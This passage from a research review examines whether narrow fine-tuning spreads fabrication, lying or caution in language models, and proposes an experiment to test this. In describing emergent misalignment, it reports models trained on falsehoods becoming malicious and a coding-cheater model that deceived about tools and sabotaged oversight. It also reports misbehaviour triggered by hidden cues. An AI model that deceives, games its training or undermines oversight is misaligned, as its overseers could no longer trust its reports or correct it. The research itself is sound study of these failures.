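| Probabilities on multiple-choice questions | Still favour the true answer |
| Truthfulness probe on internal activations | Separates truth from the trained kind of falsehood less well, especially at the most wrong levels |

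The contrast between the first two rows is the main reason to call this lying, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model, trained only on free-text answers, learned a habit that does not apply to multiple choice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that supervised fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, not what it believes, and that a model trained to say false things may have acquired only a reflex. Such a habit can be at most part of the explanation, because it would not account for the model also becoming malicious on unrelated questions.

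The probe result is some evidence against the dishonesty view, because it suggests that the model had begun to represent the falsehoods as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found something similar in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They scored statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, the scores of falsehoods those figures would have believed rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the model, the scores of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

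They also attributed false claims to the models and asked the models whether they were sure. The misaligned model defended 56% of the claims, compared with 14% for the role-playing models. A misaligned model may therefore partly believe some of what it says. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

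### One false fact at a time

In a more controlled experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues held the false claim constant and varied how the model learned it. They chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred to the false alternative, including the result of the Brexit referendum and the name of the largest ocean. For each fact, they made two false datasets and matched controls that stated the truth.

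For one of the false datasets, the researchers told the model that wrote the answers to respond incorrectly, for instance as if Britain had voted to remain in the European Union, and never to admit that this was false. For the other, they described a world in which Remain had won, with all its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. Both datasets used the same questions, which ranged from pub quizzes to planning a weekend in Paris. Again, they removed the instructions before fine-tuning.

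They used the truthfulness probe to measure how much of the original belief survived:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive value means that the model still represents the truth as true, and a negative value means that the falsehood has taken its place.

All the models trained on the first kind of dataset asserted the falsehood, but they differed in how far they still represented the truth. Models that kept more of their belief in the truth were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the second set. The 0.96 apparently excludes the Pluto model, which was more misaligned than its remaining belief predicted.

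Making the falsehood part of a coherent story reduced misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the remaining fact, about mitochondria, the story reduced misalignment on the Betley questions but made no difference on the second set. The reduction was large for Pluto and the largest ocean, and almost zero for some recent news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. In most cases, the story had made the model represent the falsehood as more true than the fact. But belief did not explain the whole reduction, because models trained on the story were less misaligned even when the original belief had survived to the same degree.

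One possible reason is that the models inherited an attitude from the answers they were trained on. One set of answers came from a model told to mislead, and the other from a model told that it was speaking the truth. Traces of those attitudes could remain in the wording. A simple word-count classifier could tell the two sets apart with 89% accuracy, but only 60% on facts it had not seen, so any shared trace must be subtle. Wang and colleagues raised a similar worry about earlier experiments on emergent misalignment, but found that the effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where the model has no misleading answers to imitate. Inherited attitudes are therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment, though they could still explain part of the difference here.

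The two sets of experiments also show different patterns, although Villegas-Suarez and colleagues apply the term "internal inconsistency" to both. Misalignment was greatest where the probe had most trouble telling truth from falsehood in the experiments with five levels of wrongness, but where it could still tell them apart easily in the single-fact experiments. Training on thousands of wrong answers may disturb the probe itself. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment rotated the direction that represents truth (the cosine between old and new was about 0.58), so they trained a new probe for each model. The single-fact comparison is better evidence about belief because it changes fewer things at once.

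### Lies, honest errors and inventions

If these results hold up, training a model on falsehoods it recognises spreads bad behaviour more than training it on falsehoods it comes to believe. Much of the evidence that fabrication spreads may then be evidence about dishonesty rather than confabulation. A capable model can recognise insecure code, faked tests and wrong answers to easy sums as bad, so a model trained on them might say false things elsewhere because it has learned to deceive.

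The cheating GPT-4o model partly supports this reading. Wang and colleagues found that, besides inventing news, it more often answered questions confidently when they required tools it did not have and removed safety checks. They also found a "deception" feature, which is active in conversations where one character lies to another. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature increased all three behaviours, including inventing events after the knowledge cutoff.

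However, steering towards the toxic persona or a feature for descriptions of crimes also made the model invent more, so the effect was not specific to deception. The o3-mini model that learned to cheat is a clearer counterexample to this view, because it became more deceptive about tools and sabotaged oversight more often but did not invent more facts.

Misalignment scores also can't be used to measure fabrication. The cheating GPT-4o model invented news but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Conversely, steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make its ordinary answers less factual.

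Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. A model that says Remain won the Brexit referendum is lying if it still represents the result correctly, but making an honest error if it has come to believe the story it was trained on. A model that confabulates an answer to an unfamiliar question is doing neither, because it never had a true answer to contradict or replace. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues discarded candidate facts about which the model had no prior belief, all of them events after its training data ended. They leave training on such events to future work.

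A model could still be dishonest about an unfamiliar question by bluffing, or claiming to know an answer while representing it as unknown. To show that a model is bluffing, researchers would need other evidence that it treats the answer as unknown, such as the model saying so when asked directly. An internal signal of unfamiliarity is not enough, because the model may fail to use it.

The closest test in this literature comes from Hu and colleagues, who used questions with no answer. They report that models trained on flawed code, maths or medical advice became much less likely to answer that they did not know. This could be bluffing, but the training could equally have lowered the level of confidence at which the models give an answer.

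The persona account also implies that training models to abstain can be risky. Marks and colleagues predict that a model trained to say "I don't know" about something it does know, such as its confidential instructions, will become more willing to lie. They recommend training the model to say it cannot share the instructions. By the same reasoning, the random "I don't know" labels that Kang and colleagues used would teach some dishonesty along with caution, although nobody seems to have tested this.

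Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training models on wrong answers also changed traits other than dishonesty. They compared the models' activations on 50 neutral questions with directions representing eight traits. The largest shifts were towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Overconfidence could lead a model to invent answers without lying, since an overconfident speaker treats a guess as knowledge.

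Persona selection could lead to confabulation even when all the training data is true. If developers train a model on correct answers it didn't already know, the character most likely to give those answers is an honest expert who rarely needs to say "I don't know". A model that imitates this expert without the expert's knowledge would make things up on many subjects, but it might still pass a test of honesty under pressure.

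## How far trained fabrication and trained caution spread

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a model is fine-tuned to invent details about things it cannot know, all in one subject, and then tested on other subjects and tasks. Such an experiment could show what the model learns from the training. If it learns to imitate an overconfident expert, a model trained on questions about cars should make things up about law just as readily. If it only learns to fill in a certain kind of answer, it should make things up mainly where a question calls for that kind of answer.

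The closest studies each differ in some way from a direct test of whether trained fabrication spreads. Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same distribution as the training questions. Gekhman and colleagues tested other kinds of question, but they trained on true answers and kept the same format. The GPT-4o model that invented news had learned to cheat on coding tasks, not to invent facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on false answers, but to questions the models could already answer correctly. They then measured several traits, and hallucination was not among the three that shifted most. If those measurements are sound, a tendency to make things up was not the main thing that spread from the false answers.

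The remaining evidence is indirect, and it is easiest to judge in order of its distance from the training data.

### Within the subject of training

Fine-tuning a model on a subject can make it less reliable on that subject. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that two models fine-tuned on financial data hallucinated more about finance than the model they came from, whether the errors were easy or hard to detect.

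Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, tested a broader set of models with a benchmark called SciFactCheck. They compared seven existing models fine-tuned on scientific publications with the general models they came from. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts, from engineering to the humanities, and then listed references for it. One score measured how many of the paragraph's claims were supported by a survey paper on the topic, with a penalty for short answers. The fine-tuned model scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower in five of the seven pairs and about the same in the other two.

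The score for references fell in all seven pairs, by 0.04 to 0.14. If a model lists n references and v of them exist, its score is

2PR / (P + R), where P = v/n and R = min(v/5, 1)

A model that lists three real references and two invented ones scores 0.6, while a model that lists a single real one scores 0.33. A lower score can therefore mean that a model listed fewer references rather than invented more. The measure of claims agreed with human judges only 61% of the time, barely more often than chance.

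Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that the science models are less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. The difference in wording is tiny (4.87 against 4.84 on a six-point scale). The science model was less confident internally than its parent in the four smaller pairs but more confident in the three larger ones.

The comparison can't show what caused the decline, because the seven models differ in their training texts, how their developers mixed these with other data, and the training method. Lost knowledge, a scientific writing style and a learned habit of supplying details could all have contributed. The comparison also doesn't test how far fabrication spreads, because the models trained on a wide range of science and then answered questions on much the same material.

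### Admitting ignorance of things that do not exist

There is better evidence about the reverse case, in which training makes a model more willing to admit ignorance. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) built a dataset called HypoTermInstruct around invented terms such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They used three search engines and a large collection of web text to check that the terms did not already exist. Many of the questions pair an invented term with a real one, and the target answer explains the real term and says the invented one does not seem to exist. The dataset also has questions about real terms only, so a model can't do well by always saying that a term does not exist.

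They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. In half the runs, HypoTermInstruct replaced about 13% of the ordinary instruction data. Each of these had a matched control run with the same settings and number of examples but only ordinary data. With 100 combinations of settings for each of the four versions, this came to 800 runs, including the controls. The table gives the median difference between matched runs in percentage points. The invented terms in the test came from two topics that the models had not trained on.

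| Model | Invented terms | Supported facts in biographies | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

In Gemma, the training clearly carried over to new subjects in the same format. The gain in biographies is more interesting because a request for a biography mentions no invented term. In one example, two versions of a model wrongly called the singer Liam Payne an actor. The control version then invented an acting career for him, while the version trained on HypoTermInstruct stopped there. But this example comes from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, and the typical gain was less than one point.

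It is also doubtful that the same learned caution produced both gains. The largest gain in biographies was in a Llama model that had improved by only about one point on invented terms. Gemma improved far more on invented terms, so if the cause were shared, its biographies should have improved much more than Llama's. Data quality is another possible cause, because much larger models wrote the HypoTermInstruct answers and the control runs had no comparable answers about real terms alone.

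General knowledge and safety dropped only slightly. The drop in general knowledge was statistically significant in only two of the four versions, and the drop in safety was significant only in the base versions. The models were, if anything, more willing to help with harmful requests, which suggests that they had not become cautious in general. They also didn't become evasive about real terms. They said slightly more often that they lacked information, but they ignored the terms less often, and the share of substantive answers rose by 1 to 2 points.

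Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel examined the models' internals to find the cause. After training, probes distinguished real terms from invented ones more accurately, especially in the later layers, so the monitoring signal may have improved. In Gemma, the weight changes differed from those in the control runs mainly where the attention layers write their output, which the researchers liken to a "veto gate" added to otherwise intact processing. In Llama, the weight changes differed from the controls almost everywhere.

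The direction for uncertainty was nearly at right angles to the directions for knowledge and safety, with average cosines of at most about 0.02. The researchers take this as a sign that a model can become humbler without losing knowledge. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's activations, typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. So although the result rules out a large overlap, it doesn't show that training built a separate mechanism.

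A related skill, detecting hallucinations in given material, spread less well. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models for this task on 5,000 pairs of examples. The models improved on other Chinese texts but got worse on English texts and on records of agents at work. Finding errors in someone else's text differs from monitoring one's own answers, but the result gives reason not to assume that skill at checking carries over to new material.

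### From mathematics to questions of fact

Training on mathematics can change how models respond to unrelated questions. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Afterwards, all four were less likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, including both maths problems with missing information and factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

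The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a number the solution needs. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Model | Unanswerable factual questions refused, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable maths | School maths solved, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
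| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |

The reward explains much of this. A model earned 1 for solving an answerable problem or for abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model thinks that a problem has no answer with probability q, and that it would solve the problem with probability p if there is one. Answering then has an expected reward of (1 − q)p, and abstaining has an expected reward of q, so abstaining is better when

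q > p / (1 + p)

In ordinary training every problem has an answer, so q is zero and a model never gains by abstaining. If a tenth of the problems are unanswerable, a model that can't tell which ones should abstain whenever its chance of solving a problem is below about 11%. If it can recognise unanswerable problems, it should abstain on those too.

This is the closest published result to showing that fabrication spreads from one subject to another. The models were not rewarded for inventing answers, but maths training that never rewarded abstention also made them abstain less on factual questions. Including a small share of unanswerable maths problems then greatly increased abstention.

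There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. First, every training problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" in a set format if the model didn't know the answer. This cue stayed the same when the subject changed, and the tests counted refusals in the same format. Second, Song and colleagues included no answerable factual questions. In maths the models were clearly selective, since they still solved most of the school problems. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned something about what it doesn't know and be equally selective about facts. Or its threshold for answering may simply have risen, so that it refuses nearly every question that is not maths.

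### Inventing tools

Language models increasingly work as agents that call external tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. An agent that calls a tool it doesn't have and makes up the result is fabricating an account of its own work. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested for this with 296 tools and two tasks. In the first task, the user asked the model to use a named tool, but the model had no tools. In the second, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

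Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to use tools, one with a written reasoning step before each call and one without. They then tried to undo the damage to the version that reasoned.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Tool training without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
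| Tool training with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |
| The same, told not to use tools it lacks | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| The same, trained to prefer honest responses | 55.8% | 71.4% |

A model rewarded for calling tools might be expected to call them too often, so these results alone are weak evidence of a general disposition. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the same model on school maths problems, without tools. Its hallucination rates on both tool tasks still rose as training continued. The researchers conclude that rewarding confident reasoning teaches the model a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible but unsupported content.

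That may be right, and it fits the results of Song and colleagues. But Yin and colleagues also found signs of damage. Training on maths hardly changed the model's representations of maths problems (similarity was over 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it changed the representations of tool requests much more (similarity was below 0.75 in the early and middle layers). A model that has become worse at processing tool requests could fail to detect a missing tool without having become more disposed to invent things.

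The tasks also measure more than fabrication. A user who asks for a tool by name implies that it exists, so the model may be going along with a false assumption. Using a calculator for a weather question also counts as a hallucination, though it is closer to a bad choice of tool. The hallucination rate can also change without any training. With the same parameters, Qwen3 8B hallucinated on 56.8% of the irrelevant-tool tasks when it reasoned before answering and 36.2% when it answered immediately.

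### Why caution may spread more easily than fabrication

If training a model to admit ignorance in one subject makes it abstain in others, its behaviour in all of them must depend on something they share. A natural candidate is a shared control step. If questions about films, towns and diseases all pass through it, raising its threshold for answering would make the model more cautious about all of them. Lowering the threshold should increase fabrication across the same subjects, and the results from maths training are consistent with this.

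Training a model to fabricate in one subject wouldn't necessarily lower the shared threshold. A model that learns to say "I don't know" in one subject has already learned the words it needs in every other, but a fabricated answer needs details specific to its subject, such as symptoms for an invented disease or a location for an invented town. A model trained to invent symptoms could reduce its loss by learning to write convincing ones, without any change in how it answers questions about towns.

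Fabrication also has less room to grow. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested 15 existing models on questions about invented terms, and even the best, Llama 3.1 405B, responded properly to only about 21%. If a model already makes something up four times out of five, further training in fabrication can hardly show up on such a test. This problem is smaller for models that normally abstain, and fine-tuning does seem able to weaken their ability to abstain. According to Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, earlier work on *SEAT* (2025), a method for teaching models about new people and things while preserving abstention, showed that standard fine-tuning makes models less able to say "I don't know".

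Finally, the HypoTermInstruct training examples cover 16 of the dataset's 20 topics, so the training was not very narrow. Like the varied requests that Becker and colleagues used, this range of topics makes a general rule easier to learn.

### Tendencies that need a cue

Testing a model on subjects other than those it was fine-tuned on can also miss a tendency it has. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or malicious answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a standard truthfulness test did not fall, but the researchers ran that test only without mentioning fish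 or the sea.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code, 25% were misaligned. After training on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 good conversations reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.41% with the coding instructions, which was still about ten times the rate without them.

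The most relevant dataset is Obvious Lies, a set of 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. Dubiński and colleagues used it to study inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, to make the model less likely to adopt it in general. The instruction was to answer trivia questions incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. When the tests included the same instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of non-trivia questions if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and to 21.6% if the wrong answers came from another model.

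Cues can be hard for an evaluator to guess without knowing the training data. In another experiment, models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" again took on an unwanted persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

These experiments measured misalignment, not invented facts, so they don't show that a cue can trigger fabrication. If one can, the effect would be hard to see in ordinary averages. Suppose a model invents answers to 80% of unfamiliar questions when a cue is present and to 10% otherwise. If 2% of the test questions contain the cue, the overall rate is 11.4%, close to the 10% rate without it.

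Once the cue appears, a model with such a tendency may misbehave on many subjects, but the conditions that trigger the behaviour are narrow. Every disposition shows itself only under some conditions, as a fragile glass breaks only when something strikes it, so depending on a condition doesn't by itself rule out a general disposition. But for a general disposition to confabulate, the condition should be that the model lacks the answer. If Python formatting must also be present, the tendency is closer to a habit with broad effects.

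The boundary is not sharp, because cues range from common ones, such as a question mark, to rare ones, such as a particular phrase. Trained caution may also depend on a cue. The models in Song and colleagues' study may have learned to abstain on questions of every kind, but only when the prompt includes a reminder that they can.

### Errors that spread by association

Errors can also spread because a model draws inferences from what it has learned, even if it is no readier to answer than before. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) argues that the same mechanism produces valid and false inferences. If a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris, it infers that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that those people live in Paris and code in Java, it infers that Raul does too.

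Researchers tested five models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on invented people. Each model learned one fact about everyone, such as a city, and a second fact about only a fifth of them. For the remaining people, the researchers checked where the model ranked the matching second fact among ten possible answers, with 0 as the top rank. A model that had learned only which kind of answer to give would average 2. When the facts were cities and their real languages, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13. When the pairings were arbitrary, such as sports with kinds of music, the results were less consistent, but 17 of the 20 averages were below 2. As few as four people with both facts could be enough for a model to learn a pairing.

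Huang and colleagues explain this with a very small transformer. Training tends to find weights with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours solutions built from few independent patterns. A simplified case shows why this fills in missing facts. Let the columns stand for Alice and Raul and the rows for living in Paris and using Java, with 1 for each fact in the training data and x for the one that is missing:

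| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Uses Java | 1 | x |

The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when x is 0, and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the simplest pattern that fits the data has Raul using Java. Minimising the sum of the squared entries would instead leave x at 0. The small transformer makes the inference only if it stores two of its matrices separately, as real models do, rather than merged into one.

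"Hallucination" is a harsh word for some of these inferences. If everyone in Paris whose programming language appears in the training data uses Java, then Java is a sensible guess for Raul. Generalising from an unrepresentative sample is an honest error, though a careful speaker would say that the answer was a guess. The tests ranked possible answers and gave no credit for abstaining, so they can't show whether the models would have abstained.

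Association is a serious alternative explanation when the test questions concern people or things from the training data, or facts closely linked to them. A model fine-tuned on false details about invented towns could infer further false details about those towns, and so make more errors on questions outside its training set, without having acquired a disposition to fabricate. Association is a weaker explanation when the test questions are less closely related to the training data. Training on competition maths teaches a model no facts about aliens or missing tools, so no obvious association would make it more willing to answer questions about them.

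## Experiments that would decide between the views

The evidence for each view comes from different models, training sets and tests, so it is hard to say how much each view explains. This section proposes a single experiment that could test all of the views on copies of the same model. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have combined them.

### Five training sets

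The experiment needs a chat model that already declines to answer a good share of questions about invented things, because a model that fabricates answers to most of them has little room to get worse. It would also help to know what was in the model's pretraining data. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) uses Pythia to compare methods for making models more honest. Pythia's pretraining text is public, so researchers can check whether it contains a given fact. Before it could be used in this experiment, Pythia would need some training in conversation and in declining to answer.

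The researchers would fine-tune separate copies on questions about one subject, such as places.

| Training set | Question | Target answer | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar true answers (control) | Where is Milan? | Italy | Answering from knowledge |
| Unfamiliar true answers | Where is Benedict? | Hubbard County | Answering without knowledge |
| Invented answers about invented things | Where is Bergadena? | Greece | Answering without knowledge, when there is nothing to know |
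| False answers to known questions | Where is Milan? | Portugal | Contradicting what the model treats as true |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | Where is Benedict? | I don't know | Abstaining when knowledge is missing |

The answers should match in length, format and confidence of tone. An abstention can be as long and firm as an answer, for example "I have no information about where Benedict is." Filling in templates would be safer than asking a model to write the false answers, because a model told to mislead may produce wording that hints at deception. The unfamiliar and invented names should also resemble real names to the same degree, since Kaplan and colleagues found that realistic place names damage knowledge of old facts much more than random identifiers do.

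The comparison between Benedict and Bergadena is especially useful because a model that has not seen either name in training can't tell from the question which place exists. If the two sets cause equal amounts of fabrication elsewhere, the falsity of one set of answers makes little difference. If the invented set causes more, the model has probably detected some sign that the answers are made up, which would fit the dishonesty view better.

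A sixth copy could have the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, as in Kang and colleagues' control. This would show whether any caution that spreads depends on what the model knows.

### Six measurements

All the tests would use subjects outside the training data, such as law, medicine and film, and some would also use other formats, such as biographies. One test would require the model to answer every question, and another would let it abstain.

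For the second test, the known items are questions that the original model answers correctly under several wordings. The unknown items should include obscure older facts as well as recent events and invented things. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3 1.7B on 784 questions, and all 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. Nearly all of those questions named a year, so the model could have been reacting to the date. It got about two-thirds of the obscure questions about earlier events wrong but never refused one.

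Probes would measure whether each fine-tuned copy still has internal information about what it knows. The researchers would train one probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to each copy, then train a new probe on each copy. If the old probe fails but the new one works, fine-tuning has moved the information without destroying it.

Multiple-choice questions would measure the model's beliefs. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes another method, based on a test for concealed information, that compares the model's internal response to the correct option with its response to the wrong ones. This indicates which answer the model recognises, not just whether it is being deceptive.

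Source attribution is harder to test. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, with instructions to sound natural, but attributed at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, to an AI. Scores this low leave little room for fine-tuning to lower them. It would be better to ask, as Ranjan and colleagues did, whether a detail in the current conversation came from the user, a supplied document or the model's own earlier answer.

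The last measurement is honesty under pressure, which the MASK benchmark can test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* describes a MASK category that tests whether a model doubles down on a falsehood it has already told. A model that confabulated the falsehood might defend it sincerely, so the researchers would also need to know what the model believed.

### What each view predicts

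The table shows the expected change relative to the copy trained on familiar true answers. It lists two versions of the monitoring view separately because a weak signal and a failure to use the signal produce different results.

| View | Accuracy when forced to answer | Sensitivity | Answer threshold | Probe for knowing | Multiple-choice belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged knowledge | Falls | Same | Same | Still accurate | The truth loses its lead |
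| Learned default | Same | Same | Falls | Still accurate | Same |
| Weaker monitoring signal | Same | Falls | Could go either way | Less accurate | Same |
| Failed control | Same | Falls | Could go either way | Accurate but unused | Same |
| Dishonesty | May fall | Could go either way | Could go either way | Still accurate | The truth keeps its lead, but answers contradict it |

Forced accuracy can fall because the model has lost a fact or because it is withholding one, so researchers need to interpret it alongside the measure of belief. They also need to sort the known items again after fine-tuning. If the model has lost a fact and correctly abstains, but the fact is still counted as known, the model's sensitivity will seem to have fallen.

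The views also differ on which training sets matter. On the learned-default view, training on false answers about Milan should have little effect, because it teaches the model nothing about how to respond when it lacks knowledge. On the dishonesty view, that set should have the largest effect and also make the model less honest under pressure, which no other view predicts. The damage view predicts that training on unfamiliar and invented places will harm knowledge of real places much more than knowledge of law or film. Worse source attribution would suggest a broad problem with monitoring.

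The "accurate but unused" result has precedents. Du and Hu found it with impossible maths and code questions, but their base models already had the signal and they did no narrow fine-tuning. Laubrock's study is closer because it compares six models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. On the question of who wrote a text, post-training lowered the sensitivity of the models' answers by 0.34 on average, but probes still separated the two kinds of text well.

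However, Laubrock also found that several base models could not correctly label negated statements as true or false, although probes could do so almost perfectly from the models' activations. Post-training largely corrected the models' answers, so training can connect a signal to an answer as well as disconnect it.

### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that researchers test each copy on 200 known and 200 unknown items from subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. The control copy answers 168 known items and 32 unknown ones. The copy trained on invented places answers 100 unknown items, about three times as many as the control. The table shows two possible results for the known items.

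| | Known items answered | Unknown items answered | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold position (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control copy | 168 | 32 | 1.98 | 0.00 |
| Invented places, result A | 195 | 100 | 1.92 | −0.96 |
| Invented places, result B | 168 | 100 | 0.99 | −0.49 |

The calculation uses the signal-detection formulas from the start of the report, with a small correction. If a model answered all 200 known items, its rate would be 100% and d′ would be infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. In result A, the corrected rates are

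H = 195.5/201 = 0.973 and F = 100.5/201 = 0.500

The corresponding z values are 1.92 and 0, so d′ = 1.92 − 0 = 1.92 and c = −½(1.92 + 0) = −0.96.

In result A, the model answers much more readily but separates known from unknown items about as well as before. This favours the learned-default view. To rule out the other views, the researchers would check that the model's accuracy when forced to answer, its beliefs and its honesty under pressure had hardly changed.

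Result B favours a monitoring failure, since the model makes up just as many answers but has lost half its sensitivity. The change in c is misleading here because c can also change without any change in the threshold, if the unknown items come to look more familiar.

The probe would then show which part of monitoring had failed. If the signal had weakened as much as the answers suggest, the probe's AUC should fall from about 0.92 to 0.76. If the AUC stayed near 0.92, the signal would still be present and the failure would be in control.

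With 200 items of each kind, the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity in result A runs from about −0.55 to 0.45. That sample is enough to show that the threshold moved, but not that sensitivity stayed the same. With 2,000 items of each kind, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.16.

The formulas also assume that the signal varies equally for known and unknown items. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found that this often fails for a related signal, the probability a model gives its own answers. In the Mistral 7B version tested, that signal varied about 1.28 times as much for right answers as for wrong ones. If the same ratio held between known and unknown items, with means of 2 for known items and 0 for unknown ones, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 would reduce the calculated d′ from 1.78 to 1.56, even though the signal had not changed. To avoid mistaking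 such a drop for a real change, researchers could repeat the test with instructions that encourage more or less caution, and compare the whole curve of answer rates rather than a single point.

### Whether refusals follow knowledge

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that suits this experiment, the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

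The method has two passes. In the first, the model may refuse. In the second, it has to answer the questions it refused. The researchers then know the share of questions refused, r, and the share it gets wrong when it answers everything, μ. They treat the tendencies to refuse and to be wrong as two normal variables with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first variable exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − r), and is wrong when the second exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). They find the value of ρ that makes the observed counts most probable, then convert it to a rank correlation:

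Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose two models each refuse 50 of 100 questions, and each gets 50 of the 100 wrong when forced to answer all of them. Their refusal rates are identical. But 40 of the first model's refusals are on questions it would have got wrong, compared with 25 for the second. When both rates are one half, the share of questions both refused and wrong is

¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π

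For the first model this share is 0.40, so ρ is 0.81 and the index is 0.80. For the second it is 0.25, so the index is 0, the value that random refusal would give.

Pan and colleagues used four prompts to make five models more or less cautious. The standard deviation of the refusal rate across prompts averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. The index was less stable for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. Across 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. Model family predicted it better, so training probably has a large influence on the index.

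In the proposed experiment, if refusals fell but the index didn't change, that would point to a lower threshold. The index also doesn't require the researchers to decide in advance which items are known. If fine-tuning erases a fact and the model then refuses the question, the index counts this as a good refusal. But the index can't replace the probe, because a fall in the index could come from either a weaker signal or failed control.

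The index could also overrate the copy trained to say "I don't know". If a model refuses again in the second pass, the grader marks the refusal as wrong, so a copy that keeps refusing would appear unusually good at recognizing what it doesn't know. The researchers would have to report second-pass refusals separately, or compare the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They would also need questions that have real answers for this measure, because every answer about an invented town is wrong.

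### A repair test

Researchers could also look for the cause of the fabrication by testing what repairs it. They would take a copy of the model that had begun to fabricate and try restoring caution and factual knowledge separately. To restore only caution, they would train it to say "I don't know" about invented things in one subject. To restore only the facts, they would train it on ordinary prose stating facts it used to get right, rather than on questions and answers, which would again reward it for answering.

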